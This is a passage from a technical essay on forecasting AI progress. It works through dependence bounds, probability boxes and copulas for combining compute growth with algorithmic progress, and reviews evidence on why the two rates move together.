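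One such hidden variable in the 2043 forecast is the amount of computation AGI needs. The forecast gives an 80% chance that it is within four orders of magnitude of the estimate for the human brain. A low requirement would make AGI cheap to run and reduce the number of chips the world has to make, so the 16% and the 46% both depend on it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this into account, but a reader who sees only the final 46% can't tell whether they adjusted it enough. The adjustment would be visible if they multiplied the two probabilities for each value of the computing requirement and then averaged the results.

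## Bounds on the forecast when the dependence is unknown

A copula, a common factor and a chain of conditional probabilities all require a judgement about dependence, and the analyst may have no basis for one. The analyst can still work out how high or low a threshold probability could be from the two marginal distributions alone. A. N. Kolmogorov posed this problem, and according to Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, Makarov and Rüschendorf solved it independently in the early 1980s. The solutions, called dependence bounds, are the highest and lowest probabilities that any joint distribution with those marginals can produce.

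### Splitting the threshold

In the running example, compute growth (*X*) is uniform on 0.4 to 0.8 OOM a year, algorithmic progress (*Y*) is uniform on 0.2 to 0.8, and *S* is their sum. Split the threshold of 1.4 into 0.7 and 0.7. If neither input exceeds 0.7, *S* can't exceed 1.4, so whenever *S* does exceed 1.4, at least one input exceeds 0.7. The chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their chances:

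P(*S* > 1.4) ≤ P(*X* > 0.7) + P(*Y* > 0.7) = 25% + 16.7% = 41.7%

This limit holds for any dependence between the inputs. Every other way of splitting 1.4 also gives a valid limit, so the analyst can take the lowest. That is 0% + 33.3% = 33.3%, from splitting 1.4 into 0.8 for *X* and 0.6 for *Y*.

A similar argument gives the lower bound. *S* exceeds s = x + y whenever *X* exceeds x and *Y* exceeds y, and the chance of both is at least P(*X* > x) + P(*Y* > y) − 1. Written with cumulative distributions, the two bounds are:

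sup max(F_X(x) + F_Y(y) − 1, 0) ≤ F_S(s) ≤ inf min(F_X(x) + F_Y(y), 1)

Here sup and inf are the highest and lowest values over all x and y with x + y = s. Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer (1987) showed in *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum* that Makarov's bounds follow directly from a known inequality. For a product of positive inputs, the bounds are the same except that the condition becomes x × y = s.

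| Threshold for *S* (OOM a year) | Lowest possible chance of exceeding it | Independent | Perfect positive | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67% | 92% | 80% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 67% | 60% | 100% |
| 1.1 | 17% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 33% | 40% | 67% |
| 1.4 | 0% | 8.3% | 20% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 10% | 17% |

The middle of the forecast is less certain than the earlier comparisons suggested. Independence and both kinds of perfect dependence all gave a 50% chance of exceeding 1.1, but other kinds of dependence can put that chance anywhere from 17% to 83%. The median of *S* could be as low as 0.9 (8× a year) or as high as 1.3 (20× a year).

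### Why perfect positive dependence is not the worst case

Under perfect positive dependence, some totals reach almost 1.6, well above the 1.4 threshold, while slightly lower pairs fall short of it. Pairing the high values in reverse order spreads the surplus more evenly.

The worst case pairs values from the top third of each input, which is 0.667 to 0.8 for *X* and 0.6 to 0.8 for *Y*, in reverse order, so that the lowest *Y* goes with the highest *X*. For example, the total is 1.403 when *Y* is 0.61 and *X* is 0.793, and 1.463 when *Y* is 0.79 and *X* is 0.673. Every pair in the top third exceeds 1.4, so the chance of a total above 1.4 is 33%.

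The pairing of the lower two-thirds doesn't affect this chance, because those totals never exceed 1.27, but it changes the correlation from 0.93 when the lower values are paired in the same order to 0.33 when they are paired in reverse. Raising the correlation to its maximum is therefore not a reliable way to find the worst case. Ferson and colleagues discuss a simulation method that does this to get the most spread-out result. They warn that its output is not an upper bound on the true distribution, although some authors seem to treat it as one.

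For two continuous inputs, however, the worst-case chance of exceeding the threshold is at most twice the chance under perfect positive dependence. If that chance is p, the threshold is the sum of two values, one for each input, and each input exceeds its value with probability p, so the worst case is at most 2p. In the running example, 2p is 40% and the actual worst case is 33%.

Two normal inputs with equal standard deviations reach the full factor of two for any threshold above the mean. If their means add up to μ and each has standard deviation σ, the formulas in Schneider (2018), *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum of Dependent Normally Distributed Random Variables*, give:

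highest P(*S* > s) = 2 × (1 − Φ((s − μ)/(2σ)))

If a threshold has a 1% chance of being exceeded under independence, the chance is 5% under perfect positive dependence and 10% in the worst case. Schneider also derives bounds for unequal standard deviations and reports that Frank and colleagues' earlier formula for that case can give negative probabilities.

The bounds are the best possible, but sometimes no joint distribution reaches them exactly. Suppose two inputs are each uniform between 0 and 1. The chance that their sum exceeds 1 has an upper bound of 100%. The sum has a mean of 1, so it can't always exceed 1, but some joint distributions bring the chance as close to 100% as we like.

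The difference between "below" and "at or below" a threshold matters even more for inputs that take only a few values. If two events have chances of 50% and 40%, the number that happen has at least a 10% chance of being below one, but at least a 60% chance of being at or below one. Zhang and Richardson suggest that confusion between such conventions may partly explain why Williamson and Downs's lower bound for a difference is looser than necessary for some inputs with jumps.

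### Calculating the bounds on a grid

The formulas require a search over infinitely many splits, which a computer can't carry out directly. Williamson and Downs gave a practical method that uses the same N intervals of equal probability as their method for convolution. If the intervals are numbered from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, interval i of the result comes from two searches:

1. For its upper end, add the upper ends of every pair of intervals whose numbers total N + i, and keep the smallest sum.
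2. For its lower end, add the lower ends of every pair whose numbers total i + 1, and keep the largest sum.

With N = 3, the intervals' upper ends are 0.533, 0.667 and 0.8 for *X* and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for *Y*. For interval 2 of the result, the interval numbers from *X* and *Y* must total 5. Adding the upper ends of interval 2 of *X* and interval 3 of *Y* gives 1.467, and adding those of interval 3 of *X* and interval 2 of *Y* gives 1.4. The smaller sum is 1.4, so at least two-thirds of the probability lies at or below 1.4.

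The complete result is three intervals, 0.6 to 1.2, 0.8 to 1.4 and 1.0 to 1.6, each with probability 1/3. The calculation is simpler than convolution because it produces N intervals directly, with nothing to sort or condense. Like the convolution method, it rounds outward at thresholds that don't line up with the grid.

### Probability boxes

The result is a pair of cumulative curves instead of a single distribution. The set of all distributions whose cumulative curves lie between these two curves is a probability box, or p-box, which can serve as an input to the next calculation. To add two p-boxes, the analyst applies the lower formula to the two lower curves and the upper formula to the two upper curves. To subtract one p-box from another, the analyst applies each formula to the lower curve of one and the upper curve of the other.

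The two curves can also represent an input whose shape is uncertain, as in the enclosing method for convolution. If an expert gives only absolute limits for *X*, the upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the lower limit, and the lower curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the upper limit. Ferson and colleagues point out that when one input is known only as an interval, its dependence on the other usually does not affect the bounds on their sum.

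In the running example, if *X* is known only to lie between 0.4 and 0.8, it could always be 0.8. *S* would then exceed 1.4 whenever *Y* exceeds 0.6, which has a 33% chance. This bound and all the others in the table are the same as before. Without any information about dependence, knowing that *X* is uniform doesn't tighten the bounds beyond what its range already gives.

P-boxes can still give much narrower results than interval analysis when the inputs have distributions. Constantinides and colleagues used them to study rounding errors in a correction to satellite-navigation readings, where one input has no upper limit. Worst-case analysis over the computer's whole number range gave a maximum error of 4.3 × 10²⁸⁶ degrees. Their method gave a maximum of 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ degrees after leaving out at most one outcome in a million.

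### Why the bounds loosen over many steps

A p-box usually contains some distributions that no joint distribution of the inputs can produce. The next step in the calculation includes them, so its bounds are wider than necessary.

For example, suppose compute growth in each year is uniform on 0.4 to 0.8 OOM, with unknown dependence between years. An analyst wants to know the chance that growth averages more than 0.733 OOM (5.4×) a year. The chance that growth exceeds this value in any one year is one in six. If the analyst adds the years one at a time, the upper bound on the chance for the average is the number of years divided by six, up to 100%.

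| Years | Independent | Same rate every year | Best possible upper bound | Upper bound from adding one year at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6% | 17% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.33% | 17% | 33% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 17% | 33% | 100% |

Considering all the years together gives the best possible bound. Suppose the average exceeds 0.733 with probability q. In those cases, each year's mean growth is at most the mean of the top fraction q of its distribution, which is 0.8 − 0.2q. That mean must be at least 0.733, so q is at most 1/3, however many years there are.

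The bounds also widen when an input appears twice. Subtracting *X* from *S* should return *Y*, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8. But if the analyst treats the dependence between *S* and *X* as unknown, the p-box runs from −0.2 to 1.2.

### What a known sign or correlation adds

Analysts often know whether two inputs tend to move together, even if they can't say how strongly. The usual way to express this is positive quadrant dependence, which means that, for any two thresholds, both inputs are above them at least as often as they would be if the inputs were independent. Negative quadrant dependence means that both are above them at most as often as they would be if independent.

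Positive dependence raises the lower bound in the running example. *S* exceeds 1.4 whenever both inputs exceed 0.7, and the chance that both do is at least 25% × 16.7%, or 4.2%. The upper bound from the formula for positive quadrant dependence is still 33%.

Knowing that the dependence is negative is more useful here. *S* can exceed 1.4 only if both inputs exceed 0.6. Under negative quadrant dependence, the chance of that is at most 50% × 33.3%, or 16.7%, which halves the upper bound.

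Ferson and colleagues found that assuming positive quadrant dependence noticeably tightened the bounds for a sum of two inputs, each uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to 25, but helped least in the tails. The assumption is stronger than it sounds, because even a correlation of 0.999 doesn't establish it.

Knowing the correlation tightens the bounds surprisingly little. For the same two inputs, specifying a correlation of zero didn't tighten the bounds in the tails at all, and specifying 0.5 hardly did. A correlation averages over the whole joint distribution, so it only loosely constrains the one corner that determines a tail probability.

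The running example shows the same effect. The analyst can pair the top third of *Y* with two-thirds of the *X* values above 0.6, spread across that range, instead of with only the top third of *X*, and pair the remaining values in reverse order. The chance of exceeding 1.4 is still 33%, but the correlation is only about 0.06. Mixing in about 5% perfect negative dependence brings the correlation to zero and leaves the chance at almost 32%. The sum of two uncorrelated inputs can therefore have nearly four times the tail probability that convolution gives.

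### Bounds for more than two inputs

The grid method finds the best possible bounds for two inputs. Kreinovich and Ferson show in *Computing Best-Possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum of Several Variables* that finding them for several inputs is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Blanchet, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Convolution Bounds on Quantile Aggregation*, give a limit that is easier to calculate. The name refers to infimal convolution, which takes a minimum over ways of dividing a quantity and is not the operation for adding independent inputs. The limit on percentile t of the sum, with t between 0 and 1, comes from three steps:

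1. Divide the top 1 − t of the probability into a shared part β₀ and one part βᵢ for each input.
2. For each input, set aside the highest βᵢ of its distribution and average the next β₀.
3. Add these averages over all inputs, and choose the division that makes the total smallest.

In the ten-year example, with t = 2/3, the best division puts the whole third into β₀. The average over the top third is 0.733 for each year and 7.33 for all ten, which agrees with the direct argument.

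The limit is always valid, and Blanchet and colleagues prove that it is the best possible for two inputs. It is also the best possible for any number of inputs if their densities all fall or all rise beyond percentile t, and in some cases where high values of different inputs never have to coincide. Lognormal densities fall above the median, so the limit is the best possible for the upper percentiles of a sum of lognormal inputs. For other shapes it can be higher than necessary, but the paper's numerical tests suggest that it is usually close.

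In the worst case under this division, the inputs offset one another in the shared part so that their total stays constant. When one input takes a value from the part set aside for it, the others are relatively low. The worst case for a percentile therefore doesn't combine several extreme values, because a few very large totals would use up high values that could have lifted other totals over the threshold.

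### Which distributions the sum can have

Each bound is the worst case at one threshold, and different thresholds can require different arrangements. No single arrangement can produce every figure in the "highest possible" column of the first table, because *S* would then be uniform on 1.0 to 1.6, with a mean of 1.3, whereas the mean of *S* is 1.1 under any dependence.

Chaudhary and Khandelwal (2026), in *Sums of Two Dependent Uniform Random Variables*, determine exactly which distributions are possible when both inputs are uniform on 0 to 1. Their simplest condition involves two thresholds, for any η between 0 and 1:

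P(*S* ≥ 2η) + P(*S* ≥ 1 + η) ≤ 2(1 − η)

This follows from counting how many of the two inputs are at least η. If *S* is at least 2η, the count is at least one. If *S* is at least 1 + η, the count is two, because neither input can exceed 1. The left side is therefore at most the average count, which is 2(1 − η).

The same counting works for the running example, even though its inputs have different ranges. If *S* is at least 1.2, at least one input is 0.6 or more, and if *S* is at least 1.4, both are. The average number of inputs at 0.6 or more is 1/2 + 1/3, so the chances of reaching 1.2 and 1.4 can't add up to more than 83%. Taken separately, their upper bounds are 67% and 33%, but if the chance of reaching 1.4 is 33%, the chance of reaching 1.2 can't be more than 50%.

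This can rule out a distribution that satisfies every single-threshold bound. For example, no dependence between two inputs uniform on 0 to 1 can make their sum equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.4. That distribution has the correct mean and lies inside the p-box, but with η = 0.3 the left side is 100% + 50% = 150%, which exceeds the right side, 140%.

Chaudhary and Khandelwal prove that a distribution on 0 to 2 with a mean of 1 is possible exactly when it satisfies every condition of this kind, including those with more thresholds. The result also covers two inputs that share any other distribution with absolute limits, but it does not cover inputs with different distributions.

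### Should a forecaster use the bounds?

The main argument for dependence bounds is that analysts don't have to invent a correlation to use them. Ferson and colleagues object to treating a lack of evidence about dependence as evidence of independence. They also argue that a conclusion is more convincing if the analyst can show that the uncertainty is as small as the information allows.

The main argument against these bounds is that the worst case can be very unlikely. Even Blanchet and colleagues accept that allowing every kind of dependence may be "very conservative" in some situations. For *S* to have a 33% chance of exceeding 1.4, the top third of values for algorithmic progress must occur together with the top third for compute growth. Within that third, faster progress must come with slower compute growth, and the two must balance closely enough that no total falls below 1.4. It is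 hard to think of an economic reason for this pattern, and a different threshold would require a different pattern.

That is a good reason not to use 33% as a forecast, but the bound is still correct. A planner who would act only if the chance of exceeding 1.4 were above 40% can decide not to act, because no kind of dependence makes the chance that high. A planner who would act at 10% can't decide from a range of 0% to 33%, because it includes values both below and above 10%.

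The method works best when people have measured each marginal distribution well but have never observed the inputs together. Chaudhary and Khandelwal's problem arose from television audiences, where broadcast and internet-connected television have separate figures but nobody observes the overlap. In forecasts of AI progress, the marginals come from rough expert judgement, but the experts often know something about why the inputs would move together. The bounds are guaranteed only if the marginals are right, so an overconfident range for *Y* could introduce more error than any assumption about dependence.

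When the range is too wide for a decision, the analyst can ask the experts about a condition that must hold for *S* to exceed the threshold. *S* can exceed 1.4 only if both inputs exceed 0.6, so the analyst can ask how likely it is that both do. If the answer is 20%, the upper bound on the probability that *S* exceeds 1.4 falls from 33% to 20%, and the analyst doesn't have to specify a copula or a correlation coefficient.

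## Why compute growth and algorithmic progress move together

Given only the marginal distributions of compute growth (*X*) and algorithmic progress (*Y*), the chance that effective compute grows by more than 1.4 OOM a year could be anywhere from 0% to 33%. To narrow that range, a forecaster needs reasons to expect the two to move together or apart. Most known mechanisms make them move together, although the errors in estimates of the two rates can be negatively correlated.

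### Current estimates of the two rates

Estimates of compute growth are similar. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses a 2024 figure of 4.1× a year for notable models (0.61 OOM), and Epoch AI's 2026 figure for frontier language models is 5× a year (0.70 OOM).

Algorithmic progress is much less certain. The 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* compared hundreds of models and put the gain at 2.8× a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT, tried to reconstruct that gain from experiments and reached 2.1×. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, inferred the rate of progress from the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, then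 compared capability with training compute.

| Basis of the estimate of algorithmic progress | Factor a year | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× | 0.45 |
| Experiments that rebuild the same gain | 2.1× | 0.32 |
| Length of tasks | 3.5× (1.9× to 37×) | 0.55 (0.29 to 1.57) |
| Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× (1× to 50×) | 0.78 (0 to 1.70) |
| Benchmarks, models with the best algorithms | 9× (3× to 40×) | 0.95 (0.48 to 1.60) |
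| International AI Safety Report 2026 | 2× to 6× | 0.30 to 0.78 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× (2× to 50×) | 1.00 (0.30 to 1.70) |

The intervals are defined differently. The task-length interval is a 95% interval, Epoch AI's is an 80% interval, and the benchmark intervals span the results from three model families. Even so, the figures for compute differ by about 0.1 OOM, while a typical interval for algorithms is more than 1 OOM wide.

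Much of the width in the benchmark estimates comes from uncertainty about how much capability rises when developers train the same kind of model with more compute. Ho and colleagues could estimate this only from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, each with four models. LLaMA 2 implies algorithmic progress of 4× a year and LLaMA 3.1 implies 20×. They are suspicious of the second figure but found no strong reason to exclude it.

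They restricted themselves to such families because compute and algorithms have improved together for so long that it is hard to tell from history which one raised capability. Two rising trends correlate even if neither affects the other, so a case for real dependence has to identify mechanisms that link them.

### Experiments need compute

Researchers test most new training methods by training models with them, so the supply of compute limits how many ideas they can try. Whitfill and colleagues turn this into a model. Let *H* be the time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that an AI system completes half the time. As before, *C* is training compute and *A* is the algorithmic gain. *E* is the compute that researchers spend on experiments. The model has two equations:

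*H* = F(*A* × *C*)

d*A*/dt ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ, where λ and β are positive

F can be any smooth function. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. Dividing the second equation by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

More experiments raise this rate and past progress lowers it. If *E*^λ grows faster than *A*^β, the rate rises until *A*^β catches up. If it grows more slowly, the rate falls. Either way, the two end up growing equally fast, so:

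growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × growth rate of *E*

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at today's growth rates the adjustment takes months. If experimental compute grows in step with training compute, then *Y* = (λ/β) × *X*, and the growth of the time horizon in OOM a year is:

growth of *H* = ε × (*X* + *Y*) = ε × (1 + λ/β) × *X*

Here ε is the percentage by which *H* rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Every term is now proportional to *X*, so halving compute growth halves both algorithmic progress and the growth of the time horizon. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, AI systems complete month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029.

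The result depends on the assumption that compute, and not research labour, is what holds algorithms back. Whitfill and colleagues call this contestable. It also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster without more hardware. In an appendix they add labour:

growth rate of *A* = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth rate of *E* + α × growth rate of labour]

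For OpenAI, they assume α = 0.67, λ/β = 0.95 and a staff that grows 1.6× a year. Halving compute growth then lowers the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so they conclude that labour has little effect on the predictions.

That holds for time horizons but not for the dependence between the two inputs. If compute grows at 4.1× a year, these values imply algorithmic progress of 0.32 OOM a year. When compute growth halves, algorithmic progress falls to 0.23 OOM a year, a drop of 30% rather than 50%. Most of the 45% is the direct effect of training with less compute, which a forecaster already counts by adding *X* and *Y*.

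A slope expresses the difference more usefully. In the compute-only model, if the present rates are 0.61 OOM for compute and 0.55 for algorithms, each extra 0.1 OOM of compute growth brings about 0.09 OOM of algorithmic progress, a slope of 0.9. With labour included, the slope is about 0.3. If everything else that makes *Y* uncertain is unrelated to *X*, a slope converts to a correlation:

correlation = slope × (standard deviation of *X* / standard deviation of *Y*)

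In the running example, this gives a correlation of 0.6 for the compute-only model and 0.2 for the model with labour. The standard deviation of *S* would be 0.26 OOM in the first case and 0.23 OOM in the second, compared with 0.21 OOM under independence.

We can't yet tell which of these slopes is right. Whitfill and colleagues tested their theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which has models of several sizes trained with the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its compute. This supports the equation for *H*. But because algorithms were constant within each family, the test can't show whether more experiments make algorithms improve faster.

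### Innovations that pay off only at scale

Compute can also affect how useful a discovery is after someone has made it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* found that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The MIT researchers tried to account for this gain one innovation at a time.

They began with a small transformer, the design behind current language models, and removed or replaced one component at a time. For each version they measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Most components reduced it by less than a factor of two. The combined gain over an LSTM, the older design that transformers replaced, was 7.9×, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7×. A forecaster who added up the separate gains in OOM would therefore have overstated the total OOM by about half. Including rough figures from other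 studies for better data, text processing and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text), the total at small scale was below 100×.

In experiments with models of different sizes, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 fell behind a modern one by about the same factor at every size. So the switch to transformers became more valuable as training runs grew, while most later refinements did not.

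Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the 2023 level on the compute trend for notable models, the gains were:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total in OOM |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The first two rows, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. This reconstruction still differs from the original 22,000× by a factor of 6.5.

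The result is extrapolated a long way, from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters to runs of about 10²² operations. The exact multipliers are sensitive to how steeply LSTM performance improves with compute, but the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference in steepness by 25% in either direction.

If the finding is right, part of measured algorithmic progress comes from compute growth. Suppose developers keep using the same mixture-of-experts transformer and only train it with more compute. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM rises by 63% a year (0.21 OOM) without any new invention, while its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×, which counts as zero progress. With compute growing at 0.61 OOM a year, the LSTM comparison implies a slope of about 0.35 OOM of measured progress per OOM of compute. An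 analyst who asks for bounds on algorithmic progress should therefore ask which older method the expert is comparing with.

The effect is smaller when algorithms are compared with a more recent baseline. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3×. If the company had used the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the gain would have been 2.5×. In this example, about a quarter of the gain, measured in orders of magnitude, comes from the larger training run. Davidson thinks the real effect is also small, but wants companies to publish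 the data that would settle the question.

### Shared money and AI-assisted research

The budget that buys chips for training also buys chips for experiments and pays researchers, so, as Whitfill and colleagues point out, a slowdown in compute may come with a slowdown in hiring. If the growth rates of compute and labour both halve, algorithmic progress halves as well, even in the version of their model that includes labour. The strength of the dependence between compute growth and algorithmic progress therefore varies with the cause of a slowdown. A collapse in funding would slow both hiring and chip purchases, whereas a shortage of chips or electricity would leave companies with money for researchers.

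AI systems that help with research create a further link, since more compute trains better systems, which may then find better algorithms. Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 may show this beginning. The company measures base models, before reinforcement learning, by log-perplexity, an average of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that it fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

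More compute and better algorithms both lower log-perplexity, so the series reflects their combined effect, and we can't tell from its bend which one accelerated. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

Another explanation does not involve automation. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research continued. When the company solved the problem, it applied two years of ideas and a backlog of unused compute at nearly the same time. On this account, *X* and *Y* jumped together because both took effect in the same new models. That would correlate their yearly changes, but we could not infer anything about their long-run rates from that correlation.

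The bend could also be partly an artefact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions that the test set is small and that the curve may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces, but doubts that such problems explain the curve's shape.

Evidence from Anthropic points more clearly to automation, but it weakens the link with compute. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI-assisted research and ruled out more computing power as the source. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so outsiders must rely on METR's judgement. If the figure is roughly right,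 *Y* can rise sharply while *X* stays on trend, which the compute-only model excludes.

### Ideas in place of scarce compute

When compute is scarce, researchers have more reason to use it efficiently, which could make the dependence negative. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes such a case. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, but in 2025 GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. Continuing the trend would have taken about 10²⁷ operations and, on one estimate, half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Meanwhile, researchers had found ways to improve performance with less compute.

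Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, was one of them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss leaves out its effects. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a log-perplexity of 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a better log-perplexity, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

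Progress of this kind extends beyond a few models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studies reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models whose base versions predict text equally well, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models.

These cases show that algorithms can improve quickly when pretraining compute stalls, but they don't establish a negative link between algorithmic progress and total compute. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning also need compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more compute for running models and longer reasoning arrived within the same few months. Some of the apparent shift from compute to ideas may therefore be a shift from pretraining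 to other uses of compute. A forecaster whose *X* covers only pretraining should expect weaker dependence than one whose *X* covers all the compute a company uses for research and training.

### Errors from splitting a total

The negative correlation between errors arises when researchers find algorithmic progress by subtracting compute growth from a total. Whitfill and colleagues do so by rearranging their equation for the growth of *H*:

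*Y* = (growth of *H*)/ε − *X*

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or 0.52 OOM a year. With ε estimated at 0.454, effective compute must have grown by 0.52/0.454 = 1.14 OOM a year. Subtracting 0.61 for compute leaves 0.53 for algorithms, close to the published 0.55. If compute actually grew by 0.70, the same total leaves only 0.44 for algorithms.

Let e be the error in estimated compute growth and f the error in the total. The error in algorithmic progress is then f − e. If e and f are independent, with standard deviations σ_e and σ_f:

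correlation of the two errors = −σ_e / √(σ_e² + σ_f²)

For example, if both standard deviations are 0.1 OOM, the correlation is −0.71. The sum of the two estimates has a standard deviation of 0.10 OOM because e cancels, but an analyst who treated the estimates as independent would calculate 0.17 OOM.

The effect is much smaller for the actual estimates. The 95% interval of 0.29 to 1.57 OOM for algorithmic progress implies a standard deviation of about 0.33. If the error in compute growth is about 0.05, the correlation is only −0.15. Most of the uncertainty comes from ε and the time horizon, and that part doesn't cancel.

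The benchmark estimates have a related problem that matters more. Ho and colleagues model the capability of an AI system as:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Better algorithms raise b, and k measures how much compute helps. Capability at the frontier has risen by about 0.55 units a year. The estimate of k decides how much of this belongs to each input:

| Source of k | k | Yearly gain from algorithms | Remainder, from compute |
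|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Average of three families | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

If both trends continue, capability rises by 0.55 units a year in every row. If compute stops growing and algorithmic progress is unaffected, capability rises by 0.26 units a year in the first row and 0.40 in the last. Uncertainty about k therefore affects only the second forecast.

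Real dependence can also bias the split between compute and algorithms. If larger training runs make algorithms look more efficient, ignoring this means attributing some of the effect of compute to algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a 2025 analysis by Whitfill suggesting that this kind of bias may have inflated the 22,000× estimate about tenfold.

### Which dependence suits which forecast

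If a forecaster assumes that present trends continue, the uncertainty about how fast effective compute will grow is mostly about what the present rates are. If the estimates for compute growth and algorithmic progress come from splitting one total, their errors are uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated, and convolution gives a distribution that is about right or a little too wide. The forecaster could also extrapolate the total directly.

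A forecast in which compute slows needs positive dependence, and a slope is easier to use than a correlation. Suppose compute growth falls from 0.6 to 0.3 OOM a year, and algorithmic progress would otherwise have been 0.5:

| Slope | Algorithmic progress | Growth of effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independence) | 0.50 | 0.80 OOM (6.3×) |
| 0.3 (labour also matters) | 0.41 | 0.71 OOM (5.1×) |
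| 0.9 (compute only) | 0.23 | 0.53 OOM (3.4×) |

A slope of 0.3 seems the better starting point for a chip shortage, given the evidence that researchers and AI systems can keep improving algorithms without faster compute growth. A loss of funding justifies a higher slope because it would also slow hiring. The dependence may be weaker still for an unexpected surge in algorithmic progress, since AI-assisted research could cause a surge without any change in *X*. The Clayton copula can represent this asymmetry because it links low values more tightly than high ones.

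Many forecasts contain both kinds of uncertainty. Let d be a future change in compute growth, independent of the measurement error e, and suppose algorithms respond to it with slope s. The covariance of the two inputs is then:

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = s × Var d − Var e

If the standard deviations of d and e are 0.10 and 0.05 OOM and s is 0.3, the covariance is 0.0030 − 0.0025 = 0.0005. This is almost zero, so convolution would give nearly the right spread for the overall forecast. But a forecaster who assumed independence when asking what happens if compute growth falls by 0.3 OOM would miss a drop of 0.09 OOM a year in algorithmic progress.

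## How published AI forecasts respond to their inputs and to correlation

The effect of correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress on a forecast depends on how uncertain the other inputs are and how the model combines them. Four published forecasts show how large this effect is compared with that of a wrong input or a questionable model.

### Two ways to test inputs

Changing one input at a time is the simplest and most common test, according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026). In the running example, if algorithmic progress (*Y*) stays at 0.5 while compute growth (*X*) rises from its lowest to its highest value, the sum *S* rises from 0.9 to 1.3 OOM a year. If *X* stays at 0.6 while *Y* rises from its lowest to its highest value, *S* rises from 0.8 to 1.4.

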